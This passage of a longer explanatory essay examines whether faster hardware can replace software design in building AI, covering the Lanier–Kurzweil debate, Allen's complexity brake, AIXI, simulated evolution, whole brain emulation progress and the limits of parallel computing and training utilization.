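| In proportion to n | 1,000,000 times as much data |
| With n² | 1,000 times as much data |
| With n³ | 100 times as much data |
| With 2ⁿ | About 20 more items |

A program's work grows exponentially when it has to try every combination of a set of choices, because each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. Decades of Moore's law barely help with such problems unless someone finds a better method.

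But indexing is a poor example of this difficulty. Most of the work is sorting, and the time a good sorting method takes grows only slightly faster than the data. With ten times as many words on a machine ten times as fast, a job that took an hour would take perhaps 70 minutes. Lanier's second explanation fits better. His disks' capacity had grown faster than the speed at which the computer could read them. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer reads it ten times as fast, reading all of it takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is.

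It is also unclear how much steep growth matters for intelligence. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the argument that such growth will keep AI weak depends on many questionable premises and ignores the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered Lanier with the example of the brain, whose connections operate at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. People settle for a good solution to a problem with 2ⁿ combinations rather than finding the perfect one, and a program can do the same.

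Critics also cite measured performance. A summary of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* lists chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction as tasks in which exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

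In Moravec's figures for chess, ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to about 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences explored grew by seven powers of ten. That is roughly 270 rating points for each tenfold increase, even if the whole gain is attributed to better hardware. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who is 270 points stronger can expect to score nearly five points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 270 points multiplies that ratio by the same amount. Whether the gains count as linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

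### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. If people cause the problem, a sufficiently intelligent machine could write better programs. If the difficulty is intrinsic, that machine would struggle with it too, and faster hardware would only bring larger failures. Lanier thought this was the most important question about the future for anyone who took the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil seriously.

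Lanier leaned towards the second answer, though he claimed only "metaphorical support" for it. Evolution has also produced enormously complicated systems, and it has remained slow. Bacteria can quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw the same pattern in computers, where a programmer can write a small web application in a day but has to work within a browser and an operating system that hardly change. In every case he knew, the parts of a system that could change fast could not change very much. He therefore doubted that a neural network running on an old operating system would ever become large enough to understand and rewrite that system.

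His conclusion was more cautious than his tone. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Later events are compatible with that conclusion, since hardware became much faster but researchers also found better ways to train neural networks. An optimist can add that they found those methods partly because they had fast hardware to try them on.

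### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from what a colleague called "engineer's pessimism", in which people absorbed in today's difficulties underestimate how far their field will progress. He compared Lanier to the biochemists of 1985, who had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could read all of it in fifteen years. The work would have taken 10,000 years at a constant rate, but less than fourteen if the rate had doubled every year. The comparison is imperfect because the biochemists already knew how to read a stretch of the genome and mainly needed to do it faster, while AI researchers did not know what program they were trying to write.

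He denied that complicated programs have to be fragile, and pointed to those that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients. He argued that users wait for their computers because they keep asking for new features, and that anyone content with an old program's functions could run it almost instantly on a new machine.

He also estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years. In his experience, teams of three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. That is roughly a tenfold saving in labour, perhaps somewhat more, while doubling every six years would give about 18-fold over that period. The estimate is reasonable for his own teams, but it is based on one developer's memory, not a survey of the industry.

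Even if Kurzweil's estimate of programmers' productivity is right, it supports part of Lanier's complaint, because software would improve exponentially but still fall further behind hardware every year. Kurzweil thought that the processing power available for a given price was doubling every year. In 24 years at these rates, programmers would become 16 times as productive, while hardware would become about 17 million times as cost-effective.

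Kurzweil's best example of better software was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, could not recognize continuous speech and needed three hours of training by its user. In 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every 14 months. But the newer program also ran on a far faster computer, so the comparison shows how much better software and hardware achieved together, in a field that used learned programs, and cannot separate their effects.

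Kurzweil's main argument relied on such programs. In his own field of pattern recognition, engineers used neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods, in which the program finds its own internal structure from examples. He argued that these methods let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules, and he cited the brain as a precedent. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and that describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. The genome specifies a process of growth and learning, which supplies most of the detail.

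The success of neural networks has shown that Kurzweil was right on this point. A small error in one of a network's internal values usually changes its answer only slightly, while a small error in a conventional program may crash it. But Kurzweil also wrote that self-organising systems often behave in ways their designers cannot predict. Engineers who use them avoid some of the fragility that Lanier described, but cannot fully check the resulting program by reading it.

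Kurzweil expected hardware equal to a human brain to cost $1,000 by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030, largely because he thought scientists would by then have worked out how the brain's regions process information. His date for the software therefore depended on neuroscience as well as computing, and he did not expect learning methods alone to produce it sooner.

### The complexity brake

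Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, mainly criticized that dependence on neuroscience. In 2011 he and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Kurzweil's forecast that AI would transform the world by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that people can get the software for human-level AI only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought science was far from understanding the brain and would have to speed up enormously to do so by 2045.

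He expected it to slow down instead, because of what he called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. Each discovery about the brain would reveal more details to explain. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, only rare insights would get researchers past the brake, and nobody can predict from hardware trends when those will come.

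Kurzweil answered the following week in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments of the book he was criticising. One of Kurzweil's long-standing arguments bears on the complexity brake. If the brain's design fits into 23 million bytes, much of its apparent complexity must come from repetition and learning, and scientists would not have to explain every connection separately.

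The size of the genome limits how long the design can be, but the design could still be hard to find. Twenty-three million bytes is 184 million binary digits. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day each, sixty programmers could write that many in less than nine years if they already knew what to write. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry carries out much of the process of building a brain from it.

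AI developers have since made most of their progress by building systems from scratch, without a detailed science of the brain. Allen may still be right that neuroscience gets harder as it advances, but that difficulty did not stop people from building capable programs. His forecast about 2045 has yet to be tested.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2008 that processing power does not solve problems by itself. Hardly anyone in the dispute thought that it did, and the objection does not count against Moravec's claim that people with faster computers find suitable programs sooner.

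### Insights and experiments that take time

Shulman and Sandberg took a position between Moravec's and Lanier's. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg reported that the link between hardware and AI performance existed but was "pretty weak" in many fields. Better hardware had brought striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. It had also allowed researchers to use larger datasets and to search automatically for new algorithms. Cheap computers had helped indirectly by creating an industry that drew more clever people into computer science.

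Better software often seemed to produce larger jumps in performance than better hardware did. Sandberg estimated that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold. He saw no comparable change in machine intelligence.

He and Shulman suspected a serial bottleneck, a series of steps that people have to take one after another. AI might need several algorithmic inventions, each dependent on a rare insight. Somebody then has to design an experiment, program it and wait for the result before choosing the next one. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working on the same problem for ten years, although the total labour is the same.

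Faster hardware can help with only some of these steps. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each of which takes a month to run and a week to interpret. The project lasts about a year, and hiring more people to start other experiments will not shorten it. A computer thirty times as fast would cut each run to a day, but the ten weeks of interpretation would remain, so the project would still take nearly three months. Researchers often use a faster machine to run larger experiments, which removes even this saving.

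Sandberg expected progress to be slow, intermittent and perhaps impossible to predict if the bottleneck held. Instead, AI has improved fairly steadily since the early 2010s as developers used more computation, and the link between hardware and performance has proved stronger than it looked in 2010. This counts against the idea that progress had to wait for a few rare insights. Running experiments and learning from them still takes time, however, which can limit the speed of even a steady advance.

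### Programs that write programs

Lanier argued that before intelligent machines can design their successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process. Faster computers alone would not solve this problem, and in 2000 he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could write the software.

There is now a good deal of evidence that programs improve as machines get faster. Language models write, test and correct working programs from instructions in ordinary English, and many professional programmers use them every day. Their developers trained large networks on text and code, and then on programming tasks, rather than writing out rules for good programming. Moravec described the same sequence for character recognition, in which learning takes over when computers become powerful enough, and it has now happened in programming.

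It addresses only part of Lanier's complaint. These models write code for the operating systems and programming languages that people already use, so their programs depend on the same old layers of software. They also make code easier to produce, which could leave people with more of it to maintain. The number of programs they write therefore doesn't show whether software in general has become less bloated or less brittle.

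They also don't necessarily remove the serial bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what would happen if AI systems automated research and the number of effective researchers grew explosively. The usual economic models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. The essay argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

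Even unlimited chips would not let researchers try everything at once. The LessWrong version of the essay gives the example of a network with 10 trillion adjustable values, each either 0 or 1. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many to store or test. Researchers therefore have to test some settings and use the results to choose the next ones. The author still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but that these constraints could delay it.

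## Replacing design with search, evolution or a copied brain

If computers were fast enough, people might not have to design an intelligent program. They could have a computer test every possible program, simulate the evolution that produced human intelligence, or run a copy of a human brain. Each method replaces some of the design work with computation, but leaves people with other work, such as defining success, building a world to test programs in, or measuring the brain they want to copy.

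### An ideal agent that no computer can run

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out what testing every program would involve. He assumed unlimited computing power and observed that this does not make AI trivial. Playing perfect chess becomes trivial, because a program can follow every line of play to its end, but driving a car does not, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as a general statement of the problem.

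AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number that measures its success. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, but starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output.
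2. It discards every program that disagrees with what has happened so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. This favours simple explanations.
4. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of every possible course of action, up to the end of its life.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible in later cycles.

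Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote all of this in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle and m is the final one. U is a universal computer, which can run any program q, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The sum on the right adds the weights of all programs that would produce a particular history. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but has to average over what its surroundings might do in response.

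No computer can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs, some never finish, and no general method can tell which. A computer could get closer to the right action by running more programs for longer, but however fast it was, it could never be sure that its current answer was final. AIXI therefore defines what an ideal agent would do without providing a program that does it.

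Even this ideal agent has limits that computation cannot remove. Hutter imagined two worlds in which an agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one world, action A leads to full reward forever and action B to none, and in the other the results are reversed. No agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can do well in both. A robot controlled by AIXI would also have to learn that it needs to recharge its battery, and the battery might run out before it does. Hutter thought such a robot would need some built-in abilities to survive, so someone would have to design them.

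### A version with limits

To get something a computer could run, at least in principle, Hutter limited the programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t steps per cycle. The resulting agent, AIXItl, works like this:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every string of symbols of a fixed length and picks out those that are valid proofs about a program. Each proof has to show that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
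2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof, except those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program that stays within its limits on length and running time and has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward. Performance here means the reward that a program can justify expecting. If a human-level program of that kind exists, AIXItl will match it, even if nobody designed it or knows which program it is. Hutter therefore said that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions".

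Answering those questions takes a great deal of computation. There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so the time per cycle grows as t × 2ˡ. With l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, and a machine that could finish 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose a single action. A machine a thousand times faster would need about 40 years. If it ran for 40,000 years instead, it could handle programs of 110 bits, because ten extra bits multiply the number of programs by about a thousand.

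A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Kurzweil estimates that the human genome contains 184 million bits of useful information. If computers doubled in speed every year, exhaustive search could handle one more bit each year and would reach that length in about 184 million years. An intelligent program might be much shorter than the genome, but exhaustive search could find it only if it were shorter than a single sentence of text. Searching for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

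The guarantee is also only as good as the programs within the limits. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's first report on AIXI, uses chess as an example. An earlier bounded version would outplay any program that simply looks ahead through all possible moves, if it had 2ˡ times as long to think. But such a program plays very poorly when limited to a reasonable time, so beating it proves little.

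Researchers have built working programs based on AIXI. Hutter reported in 2012 that one of them had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the video game *Pac-Man* by trial and error, without being given the rules. Its designers combined a data-compression method for predicting what will happen next with a computer Go method for deciding which possible futures to explore, rather than having it search through all programs. They made the search feasible by choosing in advance what kinds of pattern to look for, which is a design decision. Exhaustive search removes the need for design only when the program being sought is tiny. At 10¹⁸ programs per second, a year is enough to try every program of about 84 bits.

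### Running evolution again

Evolution produced human intelligence by making small random changes to organisms that already worked and keeping the changes that helped, so it didn't have to test every possibility. Moravec and Chalmers took this as evidence that engineers could produce human-level AI within the century. Moravec compared it to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before people built aeroplanes.

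Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments from evolution. The first is that if a blind process could find intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument leaves the design to the engineers and assumes they are good enough at it. The second is that engineers can have a computer repeat the evolutionary process. They start with simple programs, make copies with random changes, keep the copies that do best on a test and repeat. If this worked, most of the design would come from computation.

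Simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year might take as much as 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that even another century of Moore's law would not supply enough computing power. But engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. They could also skip the contests between immune systems and parasites, which made up a great deal of evolution, and the mutations that are always fatal. Evolution did not select consistently for intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and make the tests harder as the programs improved.

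Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and found no good way to decide between them. A reduction of 25 powers of ten would bring even the highest estimate down to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which a large group of modern AI chips can manage, but a reduction of five would leave it at 10³⁹, which is infeasible. The argument therefore depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody knows to within a factor of 10²⁰.

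### The cost of a world to evolve in

The estimate of 10⁴⁴ also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Evolution took place in the real world, but simulated animals need a simulated world, and a physically realistic one could take far more computation than a simple one. Simulating it down to the smallest particles would be impossible. Engineers could instead give the programs robot bodies in the real world, but then each generation would take as long as an animal's. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the important steps might take millions of years.

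They expected a simple artificial world to work better than a realistic one, because its designers could reward reasoning and problem-solving instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. This seems right, but someone has to design that world and the test that decides which programs survive. If the test is too narrow, the winning programs may be good at nothing else. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods do not carry over to most other problems. Evolving a mind could save engineers from designing its parts, but they would still have to know a good deal about intelligence to build a world that selects for it.

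### Whether human evolution was lucky

Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Its success on Earth, the only planet where anyone has been able to look, does not establish this. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that we would observe that success however unlikely it was. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, the beings on that planet would find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer sees.

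If evolution needed that much luck, a perfect simulation of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, so engineers would have to simulate an enormous number of planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explained the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

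- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence that there are many observers. Before you learned your room number, this made tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number cancels this out, and the probability of heads is one half.

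The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about evolution. If you reason as though you were chosen at random from all evolved intelligent beings, you learn nothing from the fact that humans evolved, because every such being would find that its own species had evolved. If you also count your existence as evidence, you should strongly prefer the theory that intelligence evolves easily, since it implies far more observers like you. With the figures above, this would make easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, which no realistic discovery in biology could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that many people would object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from so little evidence. It is hard to base a forecast about AI on an argument so insensitive to biological evidence.

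Evidence from other animals is more useful. The selection effect guarantees that intelligent observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it in other branches of the evolutionary tree. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If learning, memory and tool use had each required extraordinary luck, they would probably not have evolved separately in such distant relatives.

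Luck may still have mattered earlier and later in the process. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, so their evolution may have been very unlikely. Only our branch reached human-level intelligence. That may be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it fills the niche and keeps others out. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which extraordinary luck might have been necessary. They thought the evidence should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

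Hutter had a different worry about starting again from a simple program. Evolution performed a vast amount of computation, and the genes may store results that no short program could work out in a reasonable time. If so, engineers could still copy those results from the genes or the brain.

### Learning rules, architecture and experience

Engineers who copy the brain can choose how much of it to copy. Bostrom preferred a "bottom-up" approach, in which a network learns from experience as a brain does. He contrasted it with the CYC project, whose staff had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules into a computer. Besides powerful hardware, his approach needs learning rules, an initial architecture and plenty of sensory input.

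Bostrom thought that cameras, microphones and touch sensors could easily supply the input, so the main difficulty was the initial architecture. Experience and computation can fill in the details of a network but can't provide the architecture it starts with.

Kurzweil's plan required more understanding, because engineers would write programs that do the same work as each region of the brain. One of his examples was a computer model by the engineer Lloyd Watts, which reproduced several stages of the brain's processing of sound. Such a program saves computation, but only someone who knows what the region computes can write it. Better hardware runs the program faster but provides little of that knowledge, apart from helping scientists analyse their measurements.

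### Copying a brain without understanding thought

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out a plan that would need much less understanding of how the brain thinks. Researchers would scan a brain in great detail, use the scan to model its neurons and connections, and run the model on a computer. If the parts behaved correctly, the whole should behave like the original brain, even if nobody could explain how it reasoned or remembered.

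Researchers copying a brain would still have to understand its parts, including how a neuron responds to signals and how its connections change during learning. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that some intermediate level of detail is enough to reproduce thought, so that nobody has to simulate every molecule. They also assumed that researchers could understand the parts at that level and that computers would become fast enough to run them. Researchers would also need some knowledge of the whole brain to tell whether a copy was working properly.

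Bostrom later wrote, in PsyPost's *Five ways superintelligence revolution might happen*, that emulation would require very advanced technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". This is its main attraction for someone who thinks that AI depends on rare insights. Emulation turns the design problem into a measurement problem, though progress may still be slow and expensive.

### Brain maps and models in 2025

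Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the progress since that plan. Much of it has been in mapping connectomes, which are complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems. An online summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives most of the figures in this table:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram in 2025 |
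|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Whole nervous system, from several worms |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scans of whole brains, with corrections under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, fully corrected |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

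Better computers and software helped to make these maps. Researchers slice a brain into very thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one section to the next. AI programs now do most of the tracing, and people correct the mistakes. Automated tracing and faster microscopes have cut the cost of mapping from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. With present methods the cost would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

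Recording what the neurons do is harder. Nobody has recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons at once while telling each one apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Many of them measure each neuron only 1 to 30 times per second, which is too slow to catch every signal.

The models reflect these differences. Fruit fly models based on the wiring diagram have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, and models of the worm reproduce some of its basic behaviour. For mice and humans, researchers have modelled pieces of the brain or tested whether a computer can run a simulation the size of the whole brain.

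### Where computing power stops helping

Those tests show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. Researchers have run simulations approaching that size on large groups of chips, but they used simplified neurons and did not copy anyone's brain, since nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. Memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit large simulations more than arithmetic does.

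The worm is even stronger evidence. Scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate 300 simple neurons. If computing power had been the main obstacle, someone would have finished a faithful copy of the worm decades ago.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it usually leaves out which chemicals a connection uses and how strongly the receiving neuron responds. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute said that a wiring diagram alone "does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues found very few cases in which researchers had recorded an animal's neurons and then mapped that animal's wiring.

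*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, divides brain emulation into scanning and "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model. Nobody yet knows which biological details the second step requires. They might include the cells that support neurons, or chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, fish larvae and flies first, because researchers can measure almost everything in them and then test which details a model can leave out.

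By one estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. More money could speed up progress, and AI could make tracing and modelling faster, but people would still have to make the measurements.

Bostrom expected emulation research to affect AI before it produced a faithful copy of a brain. Researchers might learn enough from their scans to build what he called neuromorphic AI, a network that uses some of the brain's principles and ignores the rest. In that case, people would still be designing a mind, with help from emulation research.

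### Whether more hardware means less understanding

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed the more general claim that better hardware reduces how much people need to understand to build AI. Hardware can partly replace software, so a less skilled programmer might succeed with a faster computer. Fast computers also encourage the use of methods such as simulated evolution, which can produce a working system that nobody understands. Bostrom saw this as a possible reason to prefer slower progress in hardware, because such a system may be harder to control.

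Moravec's view that extra hardware lets researchers get by with less efficient programs is a version of the same claim, and McCarthy's complaint that chess programs substituted computation for understanding is, in a way, another. How much understanding a given amount of hardware can replace is a harder question, and the answer depends on the method.

Faster hardware replaces very little design work in exhaustive search, because each bit of the program that a designer already knows halves the number of programs to test. Knowing ten bits therefore saves about as much time as using a computer a thousand times faster. Hardware could replace much more design work in simulated evolution, because engineers with plenty of computing power can use larger populations and less carefully chosen tests. How much more depends on the savings that Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate.

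With enough hardware, researchers emulating a brain could model every neuron in great detail instead of finding out which details matter. Shulman and Bostrom put the computation needed for a very simple model of a neuron at about 1,000 FLOP per second, and for one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically at 1.2 million. A still more detailed model, which divides the neuron into many sections, needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one. But a more detailed model also has more values to fill in, such as the strength of each current in each section. Researchers have to measure those values or infer them from other data, and a faster computer can help only with the inference.

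Chess programmers could use extra computing power as soon as they had it, because they knew all the rules and could judge a program's play by the result of the game. For tasks such as driving or running a company, people have to supply much of that information before a search can start, either by describing the task and what counts as success or by collecting examples of people doing it well.

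## Why parallel hardware is hard to use well

A program can run slowly even when its task is clear and it has plenty of data. Manufacturers work out a chip's peak speed by assuming that every arithmetic unit completes a calculation at every clock tick. In practice, many units sit idle waiting for data or for another unit's result, so most programs run well below the peak.

The gap is widest on parallel hardware, and most hardware improvements since the mid-2000s have come from parallelism. Before that, each new processor ran existing programs faster without any changes to their code. Chipmakers then found they could not keep raising clock speeds without overheating the chips, so they put more processors on each chip instead. Computing power per dollar kept rising, as Moravec and Kurzweil had projected, but programmers now had to divide a program's work among processors to benefit from it.

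### Work that processors cannot share

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that the serial part of a program limits how much extra processors can help. The formula known as Amdahl's law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

S is how many times faster the program runs, p is the share of its original running time that processors can split between them, and N is the number of processors.

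Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 95% of the work can be divided among many processors. On 1,000 processors, those 95 hours shrink to about six minutes, but the other five don't change. The job runs 19.6 times as fast, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times as fast. With only 20 processors, it would run about 10 times as fast. For 1,000 processors to make the job 500 times as fast, 99.9% of the work would have to be divisible.

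John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories answered in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. They keep the running time about the same and do more in it. His formula is:

S = (1 − p) + p × N

Here p is the fraction of running time spent on parallel work, measured on the parallel machine rather than on a single processor. If a job takes an hour on 1,000 processors and p is 95%, a single processor would need 3 minutes for the serial part and 57,000 minutes for the rest, or about 950 hours in total. The parallel machine is therefore about 950 times as fast.

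| Processors | Speed-up of a fixed job (Amdahl, p = 95%) | Speed-up of a job that grows (Gustafson, p = 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 |

The two laws are consistent, because they define p differently. Gustafson's one-hour job is about 99.995% parallel by Amdahl's definition, and Amdahl's formula then gives the same 950-fold gain. Gustafson explained why to expect such high values of p, since the serial part often stays about the same size while the problem grows.

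Gustafson's argument fits neural network training well, because developers can use extra processors to train a larger network or process more examples at once. But training consists of many sequential updates, each starting from the previous result, and each additional example improves an update by less. A research programme is harder to divide because it can include chains of dependent experiments, which worried Shulman and Sandberg. These experiments must run in sequence, like the five hours of work in Amdahl's example.

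### Moving the data

Neither formula includes the time it takes to move data. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. ENCCS, a Swedish centre that teaches people to use supercomputers, explains the effect with the roofline model, in which the slower of data transfer and arithmetic determines the speed of the program:

speed = the smaller of P and B × I

A chip can run at its peak speed only if the program does enough operations for each byte that memory delivers. On a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and memory that delivers 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, which is close to Nvidia's H100, the program has to do about 330 operations per byte.

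- Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every six bytes, since the chip reads two numbers and writes one. The chip runs at 0.05% of its peak.
- Multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations. If the chip moves each number only once, it moves 6n² bytes, so I is n/3. With 100 rows, the chip can reach 10% of its peak. With 4,096 rows, memory no longer limits it.

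Large matrix multiplications suit parallel chips unusually well because each number is used in thousands of calculations. Programs that do too few calculations per byte of data are hard to detect. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory is the bottleneck, monitoring software can still show a chip as busy while its useful work drops.

Large training runs also have to move data between chips. If each chip trains on different examples, the chips have to combine their results before the next update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of one common way of sharing a network between 64 chips at roughly 10–15%.

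If the network is too large for one chip, engineers can also divide its layers among several chips, so that each chip handles one stage of the work, as on an assembly line. The later chips are idle at the start of each batch of examples, and the earlier ones at the end. With four chips and a batch split into 12 parts, the batch takes 15 turns and each chip works for 12 of them, so it is idle 20% of the time. The guide gives 15–25% for four stages.

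The location of the chips also affects speed. On a cluster of 512 chips, according to the guide, the same computation can run two to three times slower on machines chosen at random than on machines close together, because the network gets congested.

### What share of the peak training runs reach

Engineers usually report the combined effect of these losses as model FLOPs utilization:

utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

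Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, or adjustable value, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to change the network. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second processes 5,000 tokens per second, it performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for training, so its utilization is 30%.

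The guide recommends aiming for utilization above 40% of the hardware's rated speed, but recent runs have often fallen short. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model trained on Nvidia's B300 chips, optimization raised utilization to 21% while training ran steadily. The average, including the slow periods after restarts, was 18%.

An older and much larger run, Google's training of PaLM on 6,144 of its own chips, did better. *MatMul Part1* (2025), a set of slides from the C++Now programmers' conference, gives the run's utilization as 57.8%, but that figure includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. Google's figure without the repeated work was about 46%.

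Such differences in counting are common. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model trained on 256 GB200 chips. The training software first reported 26% efficiency. Including repeated calculations that it had left out raised the figure to 33%, although the chips ran no faster.

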